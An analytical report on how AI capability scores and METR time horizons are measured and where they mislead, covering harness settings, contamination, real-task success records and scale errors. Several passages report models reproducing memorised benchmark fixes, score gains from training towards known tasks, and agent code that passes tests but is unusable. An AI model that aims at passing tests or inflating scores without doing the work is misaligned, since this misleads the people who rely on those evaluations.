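Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much the test set-up can affect a score. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the system had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the system's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

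GPT-6 Astra's results on the games that ARC Prize keeps partly private show a still larger effect:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

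The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the first row is the fairest measure of the harness's effect. On a logistic curve, 62.7% and 98.6% are 3.7 units of log-odds apart. Even if the benchmark had a steep slope of 3, that gap would correspond to a 1.2-unit difference in ability, which is more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the original version of Epoch AI's scale.

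Only the Standard harness tests every developer's system under the same conditions, so GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on that harness is the score to compare with other companies' results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had published it too. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% can't be used as a Provider Adapter score either, because OpenAI measured it on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder.

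The Standard harness tests every system under the same conditions, but it will lower the scores of systems trained to rely on their earlier reasoning more than those of other systems. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, which is sensible for customers who want to know what those products can do. The Provider Adapter harness is arguably also fairer for comparing AI with people, because people remember their own thoughts between moves.

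### Training towards known tasks

Developers can also raise a score by training on the test's answers or on similar tasks. OpenAI looked for signs of training on the answers in SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. This shows that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores.

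Critics of METR's chart have raised the second possibility. During 2025, the best horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five, yet METR's original data had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Most HCAST tasks in this range are cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning problems, and their topics are listed publicly, so a developer could write or buy similar exercises. With so few tasks, one or two more successes would raise the horizon noticeably. Developers could raise it this way without intending to, since they have commercial reasons to train for these skills anyway.

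A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's fitted horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours but failed every task of two to four hours, so its fitted horizon was only 59 minutes. The longer group had just six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity competitions. The critics suspect that Anthropic had avoided training in that field for safety reasons. If so, the low horizon partly reflected a decision about one subject.

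Defenders of the chart reply that the exponential trend covers six years and that other datasets also show exponential growth. This is a good answer to the claim that training towards 14 tasks created the whole trend, because the older systems' horizons depend on much shorter tasks. It is weaker against the claim that such training made progress look faster in 2025, because data from earlier years can't show whether it did. The other datasets are also weak evidence on this point, because they too consist largely of work that a program can score.

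Private tasks protect against memorised answers, but not against practice on similar problems. ARC Prize tracks the difference between scores on its public games and its partly private ones, and treats a shrinking difference as a possible sign that the partly private games have leaked. To detect the effect of practice, evaluators would need new tasks on topics developers couldn't have predicted.

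### What a published score must state

Another team can repeat a measurement only if the published score comes with enough detail to reconstruct it:

- the version of the benchmark, the tasks included and any corrections since the previous version
- the exact AI system, its reasoning effort and the date of the test
- the harness, with its code, prompts, tools and treatment of earlier reasoning
- the limits on tokens, time and money
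- the number of runs per task and how the evaluator combined them
- the scoring rule, including how many runs the evaluator rescored for cheating and the result under other rules
- who paid for the test, who had access to the tasks and who could block publication.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath page gives the full prompt, the program libraries available, a log of changes and the limit of one million tokens, with the model forced to answer after 660,000. It also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. METR likewise disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert wants similar rules for tests on new mathematical problems, with public AI systems, one harness for everyone, stated token counts and costs, and a fixed date.

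ARC Prize publishes its code, settings and game replays, but its policy is to use a single run without averaging. In the results above, GPT-6 Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none under the Standard harness, and without repeated runs nobody can tell whether that was chance. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but the listed costs for GPT-6 Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791, so a team that followed the policy would have to stop before it had repeated the published test.

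## Comparing the scales with records of real work

Repeating a measurement exactly may reveal little about work outside the test. If METR's scale applies to real work, an AI system with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the two-hour jobs people give it. Hardly any public data could test this until September 2026, when OpenAI began to publish how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them.

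### OpenAI's record of its research tasks

The record in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes from sessions in which members of the company's research organisation used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task ended, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

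OpenAI published an update in November with a revised method and a longer series. This report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", gives the following success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates count only tasks that agents completed without human help, which suits a comparison with METR's unassisted test runs. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so agents with occasional help probably succeed much more often than the table suggests.

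Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for three broad categories, and the table combines these with the rates for narrower tasks.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
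| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Applying METR's logistic curve to the October success rates gives a rough time horizon. The midpoints of the two length groups on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart.

1. The log-odds of success are −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours, so they fall by 0.46 per doubling.
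2. The line reaches zero 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.
3. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39. The line reaches this value 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, at about 16 minutes.

Results on METR's test tasks suggest much greater ability. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, gives success rates of about 58% on 2.8-hour tasks and 48% on 5.7-hour tasks. Almost a year later, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 46% and 35% of tasks of those lengths, although they presumably ran on stronger models. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a 40-hour week is a 50% horizon, and October's agents were about as capable, the test horizon is 18 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records. A horizon from test tasks therefore doesn't predict success on OpenAI's tasks of the same estimated length.

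### Naam's comparison

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that records of real work show how badly the well-known charts mislead readers about current AI and its rate of improvement. He compares horizons on tests with horizons in real work, both at 80% success. For tests, he estimates a METR horizon from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. For real work, he uses OpenAI's records and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

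| Company | 80% horizon in real work | Ratio of test horizon to real horizon | Implied test horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | 6.2 hours |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure in OpenAI's data because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also calculates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

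Naam adds that the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He thinks automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, even in computer science, and leave out much of the messiness of real work. He doesn't blame METR, which has acknowledged the problem and worked on it. His real-world data come from only two companies, since Anthropic has not published comparable records.

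The implied 8.8 hours for OpenAI is an extrapolation. The highest METR value on Naam's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and 8.8 hours is nearly six ECI points beyond that. Using 4 hours instead lowers the ratio from 33 to 15. This is probably too low, because OpenAI's agents in October may well have been stronger than Mythos Preview, but it shows that about half of the ratio depends on the conversion from the ECI.

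### Horizons at 50% and 80%

Naam uses the same success rate on both sides of the comparison, but readers can easily mix 50% and 80% figures. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons differ by a factor of nearly 11. Naam also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best AI systems can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is so far above 8.8 hours that it presumably refers to 50% success. Comparing it with the 16 minutes would give a ratio between 110 and 150, mostly because the success rates differ.

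The choice of success rate matters even more for the claim that the gap is widening. Applying the same calculation to OpenAI's March figures gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

If test horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 3.8-fold in seven months. The gap would then triple at 80% success but grow only 1.5-fold at 50%. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because the agents improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

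Both growth rates are very uncertain, especially the one at 80%. If the October success rate for tasks of four to eight hours had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would give a far better estimate of the 80% horizon than this extrapolation from tasks of several hours. OpenAI's headline figures are therefore consistent with Naam's claim that real horizons are growing more slowly, but they don't establish how much more slowly.

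Neither horizon is the length of the longest task worth giving to an agent. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes explaining a three-hour task and checking the result. If the agent has a 46% chance of success, it saves her 83 minutes of work on average, so delegating is worthwhile even though the agent will probably fail. This may be why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily. But the calculation only holds if failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Kwa points out in his note for METR that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate above 98%, because mistakes do serious harm or are hard to detect.

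### Which tasks people delegate

METR gives every AI system the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

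Such changes could distort the trend in either direction. Suppose agents complete 50% of tidy three-hour tasks and 10% of messy ones in spring, and 75% and 30% in autumn. If researchers become more ambitious and reduce the share of tidy tasks from 80% to 40%, the recorded success rate rises only from 42% to 48%, although the agents improved by at least 20 percentage points on both kinds. If the agents instead stay at their spring level, and researchers learn to give them more tidy tasks, raising the share from 40% to 80%, the recorded rate rises from 26% to 42%.

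Selection also affects the test tasks. Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly creates tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but Kwa accepts that this selection could still bias the results.

To tell how much of a change in results comes from better agents and how much from different tasks, OpenAI could save a sample of the March tasks, with the code as it was then, and rerun them with newer agents. Grouping tasks by length isn't enough, because a three-hour task from October may be much harder for AI than one from March.

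### Whose hours the estimates refer to

The two sets of data may also count hours differently. METR's task lengths are based on the time taken by people unfamiliar with the code, while OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a colleague who knows the code, its horizons will look much shorter than METR's even for equally difficult work.

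The contractors who worked on METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Multiplying the 16 minutes by those factors gives 1 hour 20 minutes to 4 hours 48 minutes of an outsider's time. Naam's ratio of 33 then falls to between 1.8 and 6.6.

Naam anticipates this point, acknowledging that outsiders and experts might differ by as much as a factor of ten but replying that his ratios are much larger. That is a good argument against prior knowledge as the only explanation, but a factor of ten would still explain most of the gap and leave a ratio of 3.3. However, the range of 5 to 18 comes from only four tasks, and none of this applies if OpenAI's estimates already assume an outsider.

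Random errors in the estimated times probably shorten the 80% horizon too, because they flatten the fitted curve. If the log-odds of success really fell by 0.6 per doubling of task length instead of 0.46, and the 50% horizon stayed at 2.2 hours, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes instead of 16. METR's task lengths also contain random errors, but these are probably smaller than the errors in OpenAI's data because most of METR's lengths come from timing people.

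### Automatic tests and human judgement

Work may pass a test even though nobody would want to use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgement on 18 real issues from two open-source software projects. The issues came from METR's randomised trial of how AI affects experienced developers' productivity. Each had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. METR chose issues for which the developer who wrote the original fix had also written tests, and built a working environment for each so that faulty installations wouldn't count against the agents.

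METR found that agents did worse when people judged whether their work was usable than when it only had to pass the tests. Code can pass the tests and still lack documentation or be too poorly written to accept. The study covers only 18 issues, 15 of them from one project, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

Even a small gap between passing the tests and being usable can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose people reject 15% of the work that passes the tests, whatever the task's length, and the log-odds of passing fall by 0.5 each time the task's length doubles. The agent must then pass the tests 59% of the time for half of all its attempts to be usable, which shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.6. It must pass 94% of the time for 80% of its attempts to be usable, which shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 6.8.

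Impossible tasks have the same effect. If nobody could have solved a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's October data, the success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 44%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 to 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. Naam corrects for such tasks, so his result depends heavily on how many he assumes there are.

Training AI systems on tasks that a program can score could widen the gap between their test scores and their ability to produce usable work. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to write tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, and Kwa considers this hard. Adding more tasks with automatic tests would not solve the problem.

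### Messy tasks and other kinds of work

Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder, such as unclear goals, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. AI systems succeeded less often on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

That reassurance is limited, because even METR's messier tasks are tidier than most jobs. In the list of differences that Witkin quotes, METR says that automatic scoring reduces the need for sensible value judgements. Newsroom America reported that AI systems did poorly on the judgement tasks METR added in November 2026. METR also expects tasks to be harder when they involve working or competing with other agents, and Kwa adds that most projects lasting months require collaboration.

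In OpenAI's record, the figure is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code, a gap of 2.4 units of log-odds. If the tasks in the two groups were equally long, that gap would correspond to a 39-fold increase in task length (5.3 doublings) at October's slope. The difference between two kinds of work in one company could therefore be as large as the whole gap Naam calculates between test and real horizons.

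The mix of work also makes an average success rate of 80% hard to reach. If agents complete only a quarter of the tasks in one common category, near-perfect results in the others can hardly bring the average up to 80%. A researcher who used agents only to monitor training runs would see a much longer 80% horizon than one who used them for everything.

Outside research and programming, the differences can be larger still. Kwa reports that METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through images of its screen, partly because the AI systems processed the images poorly. Even within software, time may be a poor guide to difficulty. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test, is based on paid freelance jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. A job's price was unrelated to an AI system's success, and Kwa says he still doesn't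 know why.

### A wrong scale or different work

A gap between test horizons and real work doesn't by itself show that the scale is wrong. METR's scale would be miscalibrated if its tasks were assigned the wrong lengths or if its scoring accepted work that didn't do what the task asked. Records from OpenAI can't show whether the lengths are wrong, because they contain no new timings of METR's tasks. Overestimated lengths for METR's long tasks could contribute to Naam's ratio, but nobody can tell from the ratio how much.

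In METR's test on its own code, AI success matched the times of outsiders, who lacked employees' prior knowledge, so the scale worked as intended. Readers make an error when they apply an outsider's hours to an employee's work. Differences between monitoring and serving code also show that one horizon can't describe every kind of work, even if METR has timed and scored its own tasks correctly.

If a reviewer rejects a solution because it fails to do what the task asked, the reviewer has found a scoring error, and METR's horizon should fall. But the reviewer may instead reject it for breaking the project's unwritten rules, which the test did not cover. METR's comparison on the 18 issues mostly involves the second kind of rejection, because the solutions had to meet the standards of real projects.

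OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving 30 of its two-to-four-hour tasks to outside professionals and timing them as METR does. If the outsiders typically took 20 to 40 hours, most of the gap would come from prior knowledge. If they also took two to four hours, the gap would have to come from METR's tasks, the scoring or the kind of work.

If the ratio between test and real horizons is stable, users can convert one into the other. If the ratio keeps growing, as Naam argues, any conversion will soon be out of date, and forecasts of real work will need records of that work.

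## How an error in the scale changes a trend

An error that all the measured time horizons share can change their level, their growth rate or both. One formula covers these cases:

measured horizon = k × (true horizon)^g

The "true" horizon is the one that correctly timed tasks would give, and the scale is right if k and g are both 1. Base-2 logarithms, which count doublings, turn the formula into a straight line:

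log₂(measured) = log₂(k) + g × log₂(true)

On METR's logarithmic chart, the factor k therefore moves every point up or down by the same distance, and the exponent g makes the trend steeper or flatter.

### A constant factor

Suppose g is 1 and the true horizon doubles every T months. The measured horizon then also doubles every T months, because multiplying two horizons by k leaves their ratio unchanged. But AI systems reach any true horizon T × log₂(k) months later than the chart indicates. If horizons double every 4 months and every measured horizon is twice the true one, the delay is 4 months.

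| Measured horizons too long by a factor of | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 20 months | 35 months |

The last row uses Naam's ratio between test horizons and horizons in OpenAI's own work. That ratio is large, but if it stayed constant, horizons in real work would be less than two years behind test horizons at the faster growth rate.

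Kwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of error using OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at their doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the wait would grow by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years. This is why Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), treats the slope of the long-run trend as more important than the exact horizon of any one system.

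### An error that grows with task length

When g isn't 1, the chart shows each doubling of the true horizon as g doublings, so a true doubling time of T appears as T/g. For example, if g is 1.25, a true doubling time of 4 months appears as 3.2 months.

A fairly small timing error can produce that exponent. Suppose the scale is right for 1-hour tasks but gives 16-hour tasks a length of 32 hours, and the error grows steadily in between. Four true doublings then look like five, so g is 5/4. If the same twofold error built up over METR's 10,000-fold range of task lengths, g would be only 1.08, and a true doubling time of 4 months would appear to be 3.7. Kwa can therefore be right that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend, while Cunningham is right that errors in the long tasks could distort the trend for 2025. If the scale were accurate up to one hour and stretched beyond it, steady growth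 would seem to speed up suddenly, with the doubling time falling from 4 months to 3.2.

An exponent of this size is realistic, because METR's revised task suite shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by a factor of 1.26.

The effect grows with the length of a forecast. From a horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is about seven doublings:

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
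|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 months |
| 4 months | 28 months |
| 3.2 months | 22 months |

These doubling times are illustrative. If the true doubling time is 4 months but an error in the scale makes it look like 3.2, the forecast date is about 6 months too early, or about 11 months too early over 14 doublings.

The stretched scale also misstates what AI systems can do on the forecast date. If the scale is accurate at 16 hours, its reading of 2,000 hours after 22 months corresponds to a true horizon of only about 760 hours. If it is accurate at 1 hour instead, today's reading of 16 hours corresponds to a true horizon of only 9.2 hours, and AI systems would take 31 months to reach a true horizon of 2,000 hours. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the exponent and where on the scale the timings are accurate.

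Kwa and colleagues found a probable case of stretching when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using the annotators' estimates of task lengths. The horizons were very different from those on METR's own tasks.

| AI system | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
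| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified, which gives an exponent of 2.3. The doubling times differ by a similar factor, at about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days for 2024 systems on METR's tasks.

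The likely cause is that the annotators underestimated how long the easy repairs take. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to repairs in the shortest category, but the four they timed took a geometric mean of 33 minutes. In the category of one to four hours, the assigned length of 120 minutes was close to the measured 132. A fourfold difference in working time therefore looked like a 31-fold difference, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.5. Part of this exaggeration came from the conversion to minutes, because 3.9 is the geometric mean of 1 and 15. A lower limit of 5 minutes instead of 1 would give an exponent of 1.9. Only six repairs were timed, and the two collections contain different tasks, so the size of the error is much less certain than its direction.

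Scales based on rubrics can stretch as well. Romero and colleagues' estimates imply that one ADeLe level covers 1.23 of the intended tenfold steps in attention but 0.71 in knowledge. An AI system that gained one level a year in both would seem to progress equally fast, although it was progressing much faster in attention.

### Random error on the horizontal axis

The effect of random error depends on which axis it is on. In a chart of time horizons against release dates, the error is in the vertical direction, because we know the dates almost exactly. Some points are too high and others too low, so the fitted slope is less certain but right on average. (A trend through record-setting systems is a partial exception, because a lucky error helps a system set a record. If measurements have become noisier over time, this makes the trend too steep.)

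Random error on the horizontal axis makes the fitted line too flat. This matters whenever an analyst uses capability to explain something else, such as the price of an AI service:

fitted slope = true slope × (true variance) / (true variance + error variance)

Random error in measured ability shrinks the slope by a factor equal to the measurement's reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured ability that is real. Suppose true ability has a variance of 4 across AI systems and the errors have a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5. Systems with very high measured values tend to have errors that raised them, so a system that measures 5 units above the average is typically only 4 units above it. If the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of true ability, it will typically be 4 above average for that system. The analyst divides 4 by 5 and gets a slope of 0.8 instead of 1. Adding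 more systems would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.8.

*The Price of Intelligence* corrects for this with regression calibration, which pulls imprecise estimates towards the average. If similar systems average 140 and one measures 150, its value becomes 148 with a reliability of 0.8, or 145 with a reliability of 0.5. The correction needs a good estimate of the error variance. If the analyst assumes too little error, the slope will still be too flat.

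METR's success curves have task length on the horizontal axis, so random errors in the lengths flatten them. Barry's note for METR puts the standard deviation of the error, in natural logarithms, at 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. The amount of flattening depends on the range of the tasks. If the true lengths across the suite have a standard deviation of 3 in the same units, researchers' estimates have a reliability of 0.89. For tasks spread evenly between 1 and 16 hours on a logarithmic scale, their reliability is only 0.37, while the average of three timings would reach 0.76. A straight line's slope is multiplied by the reliability, and a logistic curve flattens for the same reason, though not by exactly the same factor. Errors that hardly matter across the full range can therefore hide most of the relationship among long tasks, whose lengths are mainly estimates.

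Random error in the lengths can also bend the trend. Barry's tentative 36% reduction in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon lowers the end of the trend by 0.64 doublings and barely changes the beginning. With that reduction, a horizon that appeared to double three times in the final year would have doubled about 2.4 times, so that year's doubling time would be 5.1 months instead of 4.

### Errors that every system shares

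Testing more AI systems reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose the timings shift every system's horizon by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and each system also has its own error of half a doubling. The error in the average of n systems is then

√(1² + 0.5²/n) doublings

This error is 1.12 doublings for one system and 1.00 for a hundred. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the timings, which adding systems does not improve.

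If an error shifts every system's horizon by the same amount on the logarithmic chart, it cancels when we compare systems. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. But an error that stretches the scale multiplies every gap between horizons by the same factor, g, and so multiplies the slope by g too. Adding more systems doesn't correct this, and it makes the wrong slope look more certain.

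METR's confidence intervals leave out this error because every random sample used to compute them has the same recorded task lengths. If the recorded lengths of all the long tasks were double the true lengths, every sample would contain that error, and the interval would be centred on the wrong value.

An analyst could allow for the missing error by treating g as uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. If we assume, for illustration, that g has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10%, the interval widens to about 99 to 174 days. We can't estimate the size of this error from the existing data, so the 10% is a judgement. New timings of long tasks could replace it with a measurement.

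### Lewis's objection to the units

The calculations so far assume that a correct scale exists and that METR's differs from it. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026), Lewis extends his doubts about the ECI's intervals to every existing measure of AI capability. He argues that if none of them has equal intervals, nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

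Lewis separates two steps, one from a test score to the skill the test measures and one from that skill to the capability people care about. Both relationships can be approximate and still preserve the order of AI systems in most cases, but they must be nearly exact laws to preserve the size of the gaps between systems. In his football example, sprint times form a true ratio scale, and a faster player is better if all else is equal, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

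He begins with two charts of the same AI progress. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's horizons, plotted in plain hours, sweep upwards. Lewis considers these the same picture in different units. The conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between their ability scores and METR's horizons shows how this works:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

Suppose ability rises by half a unit each year. The last column gives the score on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2.

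| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 73% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 88% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 11 hours | 95% |

The second, third and fourth columns describe the same AI systems. Progress is steady in the second column. It accelerates in the third, where the yearly gain grows from 14 minutes to more than nine hours, and slows in the fourth, where the gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7.

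Lewis thinks that plain hours are an especially poor unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to hours, that update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Claude Opus 4.5. He suggests that the trend is exponential because of how long people take to do tasks. Psychologists find that the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, and that a less able person takes longer by a roughly constant factor. Steady progress in ability would then produce exponential growth in hours.

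Using the logarithm of hours removes the absurd comparison but doesn't show whether progress sped up in 2024. If difficulty for AI rises unevenly with human time, as in the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, steady progress in ability will look uneven on a logarithmic chart too. The data also don't firmly determine the shape of the curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimates when the horizon will reach 125 years. The 95% interval is June 2031 to October 2033 if ability rises in a straight line, and July 2028 to March 2032 if it follows a quadratic curve that fits the existing data equally well. A slight bend in the scale could make either curve look like the other.

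Lewis suspects that the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from a move to tasks that separate AI systems more sharply. In METR's suite, he places this move at the boundary between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. Suppose one unit of ability raises success from 50% to 62% on one set of tasks and from 50% to 73% on another. Steady progress will then raise scores nearly twice as fast once the second set becomes the relevant one. For the ECI, he found that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks.

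The evidence for Lewis's explanation is mixed. The ECI estimates a slope for every benchmark, so it should correct for steeper ones if the logistic curve is right, and Lewis accepts that a correct scale would also produce his finding. METR's model doesn't have separate slopes for different tasks, so it is more vulnerable to this error. But when Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks, horizons still doubled about every six months from 2023 to 2025 and about every three months among 2024 systems alone. The join between SWAA and HCAST can't explain this difference, which appears even without SWAA. However, the difference could be chance, since the data included only two systems from 2023. A refit with separate slopes for the two sets of tasks would test Lewis's explanation more directly.

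### Claims that survive a change of units

As Lewis agrees, a change of units doesn't affect the order of the AI systems as long as higher values stay higher. Such a change doesn't affect time lags either. If one company's systems reach every level six months after another's, the lag is the same whether the scale is in ECI points, hours or percentages, because it is measured in months. Comparing lags can therefore show whether a competitor is catching up, even without an interval scale of capability.

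Hours also have a meaning outside the scale. A four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task, so "horizons on these tasks double every four months" is a claim about working time that can be tested with correct timings. Lewis himself expects that a different group of baseliners would mostly multiply all the times by a constant, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. Restating the claim as "AI becomes twice as capable every four months" makes it doubtful. Kwa warns in a note for METR that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an AI system needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex, and each will take a person longer to fix.

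Agreement between scales built in different ways is some evidence that their spacing reflects more than arbitrary choices. If METR's scale were badly stretched in places where the ability scores weren't, the points would bend away from the straight line that Ho and colleagues fitted. However, both scales assume a logistic curve and rely heavily on automatic scoring, so they could share a distortion. The nearly perfect match that Nguyen and Fithian found between their ability estimates and METR's horizons is weaker evidence, because both come from the same test runs.

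Thermometers once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers that use them disagree systematically at some temperatures. Physicists improved their instruments and their theory in turn until they had a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Lewis thinks AI measurement could develop in the same way but expects it to be harder. Liquids expand almost evenly, whereas measures of AI produce curves of entirely different shapes. Researchers also have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water to check those measures against.

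## Forecasts, safety thresholds and prices that rest on the scales

Forecasters, AI companies and economists already use numbers from these scales in their calculations. Some of their results would hold even if the scale had a large error, but others would change with an error of a few percent.

### Forecasts built on time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is among the best-known forecasters to build on time horizons. Naam counts both the original scenario and recent updates by the group's leaders among the forecasts that rest on METR's concept and data. A simple forecast of this type needs a current horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time:

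waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

METR measures the current horizon and the doubling time, but the forecaster must choose how long a task AI has to complete, and how reliably, to reach the milestone. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 50% success is nearly 11 times its horizon at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's November 2026 results, requiring 80% success instead of 50% postpones the forecast date by about a year.

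According to Naam, influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. At METR's steady rate, growing from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 to 4,000 hours, roughly two working years, would take 6.6 doublings, or 24 months. Reaching that level by the end of 2027 therefore requires the doublings to get shorter. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this, because an AI system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. The table shows the effect of shortening doublings if the first takes 3.6 months.

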